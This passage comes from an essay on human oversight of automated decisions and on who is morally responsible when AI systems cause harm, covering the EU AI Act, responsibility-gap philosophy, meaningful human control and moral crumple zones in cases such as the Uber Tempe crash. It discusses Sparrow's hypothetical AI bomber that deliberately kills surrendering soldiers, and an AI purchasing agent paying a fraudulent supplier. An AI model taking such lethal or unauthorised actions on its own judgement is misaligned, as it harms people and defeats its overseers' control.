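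- 2 December 2027 for Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, access to public benefits and biometric identification. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products that already fall under EU product legislation, such as medical devices and lifts.

EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* explains that the rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If a vendor sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the tool could stay exempt for as long as a private employer uses it. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Until the new duties apply,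 an EU applicant who suspects that nobody read her application will mostly have to rely on Article 22.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm even when organisations obey them. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned contested American tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. By oversight he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He sorted the documents by their central demand:

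| Demand | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | Token involvement is enough, and in most high-stakes public uses a human already has the last word |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines "meaningful", and explanations and training do not reliably help |

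Much of Green's evidence comes from policing and the courts. London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from risk scores, they frequently did so to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

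This leads Green to a second objection, that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in consulting it if it may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to use at all.

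Green argues that the same rules also shift blame onto lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concedes that the investigators were careless, but they had not chosen the system.

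Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. Agencies would then submit the justification for public review and approval. He does not propose that governments abandon human oversight or algorithms altogether.

His objection to blame-shifting applies less to the AI Act than to the policies he surveyed. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on the companies, so if a reviewer lacks training or authority, that is evidence of a breach by the deployer rather than by the reviewer. His first objection still applies, since a company could meet every item on the Article 14 list without showing that its reviewers catch errors.

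### Four conditions, and the case for enforcement

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to define what Green says the policies leave undefined. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk, and argue that a person can serve this purpose if and only if she meets four conditions. The hiring manager could fail any of them:

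| Condition | Meaning | How the manager could lack it | Counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The rejection emails go out before she clicks | Power to override and stop; authority |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | She sees scores but no applications | Understanding of the system and its output; competence and training |
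| Self-control | She can choose an action and follow through | She is exhausted, or the task is too dull for anyone to stay attentive | Partly, in the power to override and the clause on overreliance |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | Her bonus depends on filling the posts quickly | Almost none |

They treat oversight as effective when it is effective enough for the setting, but admit that this leaves open how much is enough. Their scheme is conceptual, and they did not test it on real overseers. Still, it exposes omissions in the law. Article 14, for instance, mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. If the manager doesn't know that the tool misread a foreign diploma, she cannot tell that the score is wrong.

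Accountability may make an overseer more careful, but it can backfire if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system. To avoid the report, she may let through a decision she believes is wrong.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. On that account, a well-meaning manager whose oversight is ineffective is not morally responsible for averting the risk, even if her job description assigns her that duty. Porter and colleagues likewise require that a person be able to perform a duty before anyone assigns it to her.

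A defender of oversight laws can accept most of Green's evidence and conclude, contrary to Green, that the laws should be kept and enforced. When an employer locks its fire exits, the authorities make it unlock them, and nobody proposes to repeal the rule. On this view, regulators should penalise companies that give reviewers 18 seconds and no information. Sterz and colleagues come close to this position when they warn against dismissing human oversight before we clearly understand what makes it effective, though they are equally wary of legislating for it without that understanding.

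The reply works when reviewers fail for reasons the company can change, such as a lack of time, information or authority, but not when a competent person with all of these would still miss the errors. Suppose the hiring tool predicts which applicants will resign within a year. The manager may be no better than the tool at predicting this, and fining the company will not improve her predictions. Green's remedy of improving the tool or no longer using it then makes more sense. A trial that gives reviewers good conditions and measures what they catch can distinguish the two situations. The company that wants to count the review as a safeguard should have to run it.

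### Evidence of real oversight

Deployers will need records for this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* predicts that it will matter more whether a company can show how it uses and monitors each system, keeps logs and escalates problems than whether its lawyers know Article 26.

Time per case is the easiest thing to record. It sets an upper limit on attention, so a reviewer who spent 18 seconds on an application cannot have read it carefully and checked the references. A longer time doesn't prove that she was attentive, since a file can stay open on her screen while she does something else.

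An investigator would also want to see the screen the manager uses. If it shows only a name, a score and a recommendation, she can do little except agree. Whether she forms a view before seeing the score also matters, because seeing a number first tends to pull her judgement towards it.

If she has the power to reverse a decision, there should be evidence of it. The log can show whether her overrides took effect before the applicant heard anything, how much extra work each one took, and how often someone senior changed the result back. Sterz and colleagues call options that make no real difference "pseudo-options", and an override button would be one if a superior routinely cancelled its effects.

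The override rate is the most tempting figure because it is a single number. As Green reports, European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is in fact solely automated. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle the matter. In this invented comparison, three companies each process 1,000 applicants, and the reviewer at each reverses 20 recommendations:

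| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations by the tool | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations she reverses | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Right recommendations she reverses | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 4 | 180 | 40 |

A low override rate does not show whether human review is effective. At company A, a good reviewer supervises a good tool and has little to correct. At company B, the tool is poor and the reviewer misses nine in ten of its errors. At company C, the reviewer reverses only correct recommendations, so the company would do better without her. A high rate would be no more informative, as the judges who overrode release recommendations show, and a regulator that demanded one would encourage reviewers to reverse decisions just to raise the rate.

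To tell these companies apart, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong. The company can plant applications with known errors, or have a second person decide a random sample without seeing the score. Hiring decisions have no definitive correct answers to check against, so two careful reviewers will sometimes disagree about the same applicant. How often they disagree still gives the company a baseline for how often an independent reviewer should depart from the tool.

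## Whether anyone is morally responsible for a delegated decision

Legally requiring a company to have a competent person in charge of reviewing decisions cannot make her morally responsible for errors she had no way to catch. A *responsibility gap* occurs when a system causes harm for which no person meets the conditions of moral responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and, if so, how much they matter.

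A fraudster is plainly to blame for the candle company's lost $4,800. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that argues against the gap, compares this kind of situation to stepping in chewing gum. Somebody is responsible for dropping the gum and deserves a reprimand, but that person is long gone and the victim doesn't know who it was. The disputed part of the candle company's loss is the agent's choice to pay an unknown supplier without checking it, which a human buyer would have to answer for.

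### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines, using a candle as one example. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it. Similarly, a machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it and therefore responsibility for it.

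Matthias argues that nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. He imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so its maker could not have predicted the wait. It also learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works, and even a better engineer could not have removed them.

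With one premise added, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Some learning systems act in ways that neither their makers nor their users can sufficiently predict or control.
3. So neither the makers nor the users are morally responsible for those acts.
4. The system itself is not a candidate for blame.
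5. So nobody is morally responsible for those acts.

The fourth step comes from Robert Sparrow's later work on weapons, not from Matthias, most of whose paper supports the second step. A programmer who writes every instruction herself can find an error and correct it. If she trains a neural network instead, she can only test it, because she cannot read what it has learned. If the network keeps learning in use, her tests go out of date. An agent also acts where its maker cannot see it, so she may not hear of a fault until much later.

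The purchasing agent only partly fits this description. It is less changeable than the lift, because an agent built on a language model usually runs on the same underlying model from one order to the next. But nobody can read its reasons for choosing a supplier directly from the model, and it encounters new sellers and web pages every day.

Matthias doesn't want society to give up such machines, and he thinks it can't, because jobs like medical diagnosis and traffic control are too complex for software that anyone could fully verify. He also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, and that people will respond by blaming someone who had no control.

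### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it judged that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

Sparrow thinks the programmers of an AI weapon are to blame if it attacks the wrong targets because they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that this might happen, the buyers accepted that risk. He also thinks that a machine that learns and chooses for itself eventually stops being its programmers' responsibility, much as grown children stop being their parents' responsibility.

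The military usually holds the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and she is responsible for any deaths they cause. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning may apply to autonomous weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does but don't determine it.

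The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks we can sensibly blame something only if we could punish it, and we can punish only something that can suffer. Its suffering would have to be able to move us to sympathy, or to remorse if we had punished the wrong machine. He doesn't believe machines will ever meet this condition. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who decide enough for themselves that their commanders don't control them, but who understand too little to deserve punishment.

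Sparrow draws a stricter conclusion than Matthias. He holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, because we owe an enemy at least that much respect, so it would be wrong to use a weapon when nobody can answer for its killings. Sparrow's requirement has much less force when the loss is $4,800 and falls mostly on the company that chose to run the software.

Sparrow's artillery comparison is more useful for the candle company's case. He compares the weapons of his day to artillery, not child soldiers, and the purchasing agent seems to belong with artillery too. It pursues a goal someone gave it and, as far as anyone knows, has no projects of its own. If so, the people who put it to work answer for the risk, as the officer does. Anyone who thinks current agents have moved past this point has to explain what has changed besides their being hard to predict. Sparrow insists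 that the difference is more than unpredictability, but he relies on a sense in which the machine "could" have chosen otherwise, and he concedes that this must remain "somewhat mysterious".

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow described only one problem out of four. In each, different people lack something different:

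| Gap | Who lacks what | Example | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | The people involved lack the knowledge or control that would make them blameworthy, so victims have nobody to blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would trust a fake listing |
| Moral accountability | Users lack the understanding they need to explain their own decisions | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The employee cannot tell the owner why the company chose this supplier |
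| Public accountability | Citizens lack an explanation from the officials who act for them | A government relies on a private firm's system and cannot account for the result | None, because the company is private, but a town council that used the same agent could have this gap |
| Active responsibility | Designers, managers or users lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Managers consider only the technical benefits | The managers connect the agent to the bank account without a thought for fraud |

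One remedy seldom closes all four gaps. If the software firm adds a log that explains every choice of supplier, the employee can tell the owner what happened, but an explanation that comes after a payment doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the payment. Conversely, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who knows a system is opaque, and knows she has a duty to prevent harm from it, can be culpable even if nobody can explain how it works.

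They also argue that the culpability gap existed before learning machines, because bureaucracies and corporations already produced it through the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that each has a reasonable excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the problem of many hands as a separate problem, and illustrates it with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had left out warning lights. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was determining each person's share.

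The candle company's loss looks more like the ferry case than Sparrow's bomber case. The software firm built an agent that treated a fake listing as real, and the managers let it pay strangers. Each can blame the other, but that doesn't mean neither is at fault.

### Doubts about the gap

Daniel Tigard introduced the term "techno-responsibility gap" in 2021 but doubts that such a gap exists. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) find that sceptics usually make one of two arguments. Some trace the outcome back to a person. Ezio Di Nucci, for example, holds that whoever chooses to delegate a task remains responsible for the result. Others argue that nobody did anything wrong. On this view, if a diagnostic system is right 97.5% of the time and doctors accept that rate, a wrong diagnosis is a misfortune, and there is no need to find someone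 to blame.

For the purchasing agent, tracing leads to the managers who connected it to the bank account. The appeal to accepted standards depends on whether they took reasonable care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a similar argument about bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people disagree about what counts as reasonable care in designing and using AI, so the comparison comes close to assuming its conclusion. Their reply is good for uses of AI that have no precedent, but it is weaker here because checking that a supplier exists was ordinary care long before AI purchasing agents existed.

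Peter Königs raises a different doubt by pointing out that sanctions can be justified by their future effects, whether or not anyone deserves them. The candle company's owner could cut the managers' bonuses so that they set better limits next time, without deciding whether they were to blame. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reads Königs as accepting that responsibility gaps exist but finding them unproblematic, though Lang and colleagues cite him in the debate about whether they exist at all.

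Königs's reasoning gives the owner little ground to punish the employee, who couldn't have stopped this order and cannot change the limit. Punishing her would do nothing to prevent the next loss. This counts against the fear that sanctions without desert will fall on whoever is easiest to punish, making the employee what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. His approach works well when the main aim is to prevent a repeat. It offers less to people who want someone to admit wronging them, which matters far more when somebody has died than when the loss involves cardboard boxes.

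The disagreement persists partly because the two sides mean different things by responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, by Oimann and Tollon, traces the disagreement to an older dispute. On one view, it is right to blame a person only if she is already responsible, through capacities such as knowledge and control. On the other, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, the practice of holding people responsible is what makes them responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who believes in a responsibility gap and also holds Strawson's view.

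Strawson's view does not easily close the gap. If companies routinely blamed the employee whose name was on the account, that practice alone would hardly make her responsible. Defenders of the view therefore add that blame must be fitting. To explain why blaming her isn't fitting, they would probably say that she never saw the order and couldn't have stopped it, which makes responsibility depend on knowledge and control again.

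### Answering for what one did not choose

Sven Nyholm proposed in 2018 that we think of people as collaborating with autonomous systems in the role of supervisors or managers. A sales manager doesn't choose every word her staff say to customers, but she still answers for how the team works. The candle company's managers fit this description well, since they gave the agent its goal, set its limit and could withdraw it, but the employee doesn't, having had no chance to supervise the $4,800 order.

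The comparison with a human team is also incomplete. An employee who does something foolish despite good supervision takes the blame himself, but when an AI agent does so, nobody can take that share of the blame. Nyholm's later paper with Lang and colleagues accepts that opaque medical AI creates gaps in responsibility, and opens with a case where supervision does not help. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist could have overruled the system, but deferring was sensible on the evidence he had. Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies to share responsibility voluntarily in such cases, including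 for things not strictly their fault.

In a related argument, Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for harm caused by the systems they design, even when they are not blameworthy. Goetze compares their tie to these systems to a parent's tie to a child. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would have failed to grasp something about being parents.

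Goetze prefers this to legal liability and professional codes, which can ensure that someone pays or faces discipline but do not explain why that person was responsible. On Goetze's account, the purchasing agent's developers would owe the candle company an explanation, help pursuing the payment and a serious attempt to fix the fault. The company could ask for all this without first proving negligence.

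But the managers' tie to the agent is at least as similar to a parent's tie to a child as the developers' tie is. The managers brought the agent into the company, gave it access to money and decided how much it was allowed to do. There is also a danger that a negligent firm will find it easy to "take responsibility" in this sense. The candle company should find out whether anyone was at fault before it accepts an apology that leaves that question open.

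John Danaher sees some value in letting machines make tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone, because it can spare people part of the burden of having chosen. Ordering boxes rarely involves such a choice, but suppose the candle company can keep only one of two small suppliers and the other will have to close. A manager who lets the agent choose may feel less burdened, but the supplier that loses has nobody to ask for reasons. Di Nucci would say the manager is still fully responsible. Lang and colleagues illustrate his view with clinicians who use software to run a weighted lottery for scarce hospital resources. On this view, the clinicians are as responsible as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. Even if Danaher is right about tragic choices, his argument doesn't cover a routine decision that the managers could easily have made safer.

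### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask how to design a system so that someone is responsible for what it does. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They give two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
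- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the second condition requires that person to know enough about what the system can and cannot do. She must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for the system, and be able to fulfil that role.

The "system" here includes people and organisations as well as software, so a human can do some of the tracking, for example by checking suppliers before the agent pays. Constant supervision isn't required. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a self-driving car might meet the condition unsupervised in a dedicated lane with signs it can read and fairly predictable traffic.

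An arrangement can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking condition. Suppose the candle company puts a manager called Ruth in charge of the agent. She reads the documentation, runs some tests and learns that the agent ranks suppliers by price and delivery time but ignores their trading history. She has the authority to change its settings and knows she will have to answer for its purchases. She is in a hurry, so she switches it on anyway. When the fraudulent order goes through, the company can trace it to Ruth because she understood the agent's limits and her own role.

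To test tracking, the company could change one fact that matters to it and see whether the agent's choice changes. Suppose it offers the agent two listings for the same boxes, one from a firm that has traded for 20 years and the other, a dollar cheaper, from a firm that registered yesterday. The agent picks the cheaper listing every time. The company cares whether its suppliers are genuine, but the agent's choices don't reflect that, so the arrangement is not under meaningful human control. Ruth could correct this without changing the software by checking each new supplier herself or by restricting the agent to an approved list.

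There is no culpability gap in this example, because Ruth is an obvious person to blame. Tracing alone ensured that. Tracking makes it less likely that the agent will do anything for which someone deserves blame. A company that wanted only a culprit could stop at tracing, but its customers would probably want tracking as well.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes meaningful human control as the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps. By that definition, a system under meaningful human control leaves no gap, so telling the candle company to obtain such control would be little help. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven improve on the definition by naming two conditions that a company can check. But if the company finds that nobody understands the agent well enough, it still has to close the gap by training someone, simplifying the agent or withdrawing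 it. To that extent, their account restates the conditions for having no gap, and it doesn't say how much knowledge is sufficient.

But the account contains an answer to Matthias. Tracing requires someone to know a system's abilities and limits, not to predict each thing it will do. Ruth could not have predicted the order for boxes, but she knew the agent ignored trading history. If that is enough knowledge for responsibility, a system can be unpredictable without creating a responsibility gap.

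### Blame for the decision to deploy

Few people in this debate think that current software deserves blame, and nobody can predict every choice a complex agent will make. The argument for the gap therefore depends mainly on its first premise, that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and on how much of each it requires. Gaps are widespread if a person must be able to predict the particular act, but much rarer if she needs only to know what kinds of harm a system may cause and roughly how often, and be able to prevent that harm.

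Matthias's argument needs the stricter standard. In a footnote, he considers statistical knowledge, such as that 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, and dismisses it because it is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people often answer for risks they understand only statistically, as Sparrow's artillery officer does without knowing where each shell will land.

Suppose the software firm had told the candle company that one order in 1,000 goes to a fraudulent supplier. If the company places 2,000 orders a year, it should expect about two such orders. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). Any manager could therefore have predicted that an order would probably go to a fraudulent supplier, though not that it would be the order for boxes.

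This is why the decision to deploy an unpredictable system can itself be blameworthy. The managers had control when they decided to deploy the agent, though they lacked it later when the agent chose a supplier. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue similarly that a military commander can be culpable if he knowingly sends out an unpredictable system and it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Unpredictability does not excuse the commander or the manager, because they should have considered it before deploying the system.

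Blaming everyone who deploys such a system would be too strict, since the benefits may justify the risk and there may be no safer alternative. But the candle company had easy alternatives, such as the approved list. If its managers knew that the agent could pay strangers, they took a risk without good reason.

They may never have thought about fraud, in which case it matters whether their ignorance was their own fault. Goetze describes two views of when it is. Michael Zimmerman holds that a person is to blame only if her ignorance traces back to an earlier act she knew was wrong, such as skipping the safety instructions when she knew she owed it to the owner to read them. George Sher thinks she can also be to blame if her ignorance comes from her own attitudes and habits, such as indifference to detail. Zimmerman's view would excuse many careless managers, so it leaves more responsibility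 gaps than Sher's.

A defender of the responsibility gap can reply that blame for taking a risk is not blame for the outcome. This is partly right. If two companies run the same agent with the same limit and only one meets a fraudster, their managers have been equally careless. But fraud was one of the risks that made the decision careless, so it is natural to hold the unlucky managers responsible for the loss as well.

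The reply is stronger when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child and injures him. If the maker should have expected a robot that adjusts its own gait to find a faster one, the maker is to blame for selling the dog without a speed limit. Otherwise, the injury was an accident. The radiologist's case may be an accident too, even though a death is far worse than a lost payment. The system had a better record than he did, so the hospital had good reason to use it and he had good reason to defer to it.

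Blame for deploying a technology should also depend on who had the power to decide. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it more controversial to blame the technology's developers for deployment, because they have less say in managerial decisions. The candle company's employee had no say in those decisions, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

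## How blame falls on the nearest human

The candle company's employee couldn't have stopped the $4,800 order, but she is the easiest person to blame for it because her request started it and her name is on the account. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in her position take the blame for failures of automated systems.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation. A company may arrange this on purpose, but Elish thinks it can also happen by accident, because of how engineers divide the work and how journalists cover a disaster. She is writing about public blame rather than legal liability, though she argues that blame can influence liability.

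### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes didn't help, because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

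The operators could see very little of this. The control room had no indicator for the closed valves and no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator. They had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and part of the core melted.

Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had known about trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and designers had decided what the control room would display. Those were human decisions too, but "human error"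 usually means an error by the operator.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, though the way out of a stall is to push it down. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

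French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the cockpit's feedback and the crew's responses and training. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she objects to how much of the blame they received and to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under this standard, if the takeover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. She therefore thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because the rules had determined who would be at fault before the plane took off.

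Two disasters and a selection of headlines can show how blame falls on operators, but not how often. Elish also gives a case in which the press blamed the computer instead. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that no dose had been delivered. The accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault unless a patient complained of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 at least knew that something was wrong. People seem readier to blame an operator who had some chance to act, which is partly reasonable, but a small chance can look like a large one in hindsight.

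### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by self-driving software that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates crashes in order to prevent more of them, and it does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

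| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept going at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, not in its path | Kept going |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in its path | Kept going |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in its path | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in its path | Held back from braking for one second |
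| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in its path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

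Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the car didn't alert the driver during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alarm about 12 feet from Herzberg.

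Nobody could have responded to that alarm, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data show she wasn't using it. Herzberg had been in clear view for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her or at least hit her at a lower speed.

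The NTSB was also severe about decisions that Uber's self-driving division had made long before that evening:

- *It removed the second operator.* Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019).
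- *It switched off the Volvo's own safety systems.* The factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the speed of impact to under 10 mph in the other three.
- *It rarely checked on its drivers.* Every car had a camera facing the driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.
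- *It had no safety division.* The head of operations was also supposed to act as safety manager, and there was no formal safety plan.

The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The probable cause alone suggests a careless driver, but the Board called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It addressed all six of its recommendations to the parties that could make another such crash less likely: Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of motor-vehicle officials.

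### One defendant

Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. News coverage also quickly shifted its focus from the driverless car to the woman inside it. A county prosecutor investigated Uber and cleared it of criminal charges, as Awad and Levine (2020) note in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

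Uber may have done something wrong even though prosecutors didn't charge it. A prosecutor must decide whether the evidence would prove a particular crime against a particular defendant, and criminal law has no procedure for dividing blame for an event into shares. It is much easier to prove that one person was watching a television show than that a thousand employees and their managers committed a crime by running a careless testing programme. Elish's account would lead us to expect this outcome, even if nobody in the prosecutors' offices set out to protect Uber.

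### How people divide the blame

Awad, Levine and six colleagues tested whether the public blames the human more when a person and an automated car both make a mistake. Participants read about a fictional crash in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was on a 100-point scale. In most of the studies, they also rated how far each driver had caused the death.

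When only one driver made a mistake, such as when the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver far more than the other. It made little difference whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine, so people are evidently willing to blame a machine.

The results changed when the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, as in Tempe. In the first study, a machine in the main role scored 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, though it had done the same thing in both cases. Having a human backup seems to have taken some of the blame off the machine.

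The size of the effect varied a great deal between studies, however:

| Study | Participants | Extra points of blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1, two-driver cars | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2, compared with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3, a choice between killing one person and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4, written like a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5, like study 4, with a representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

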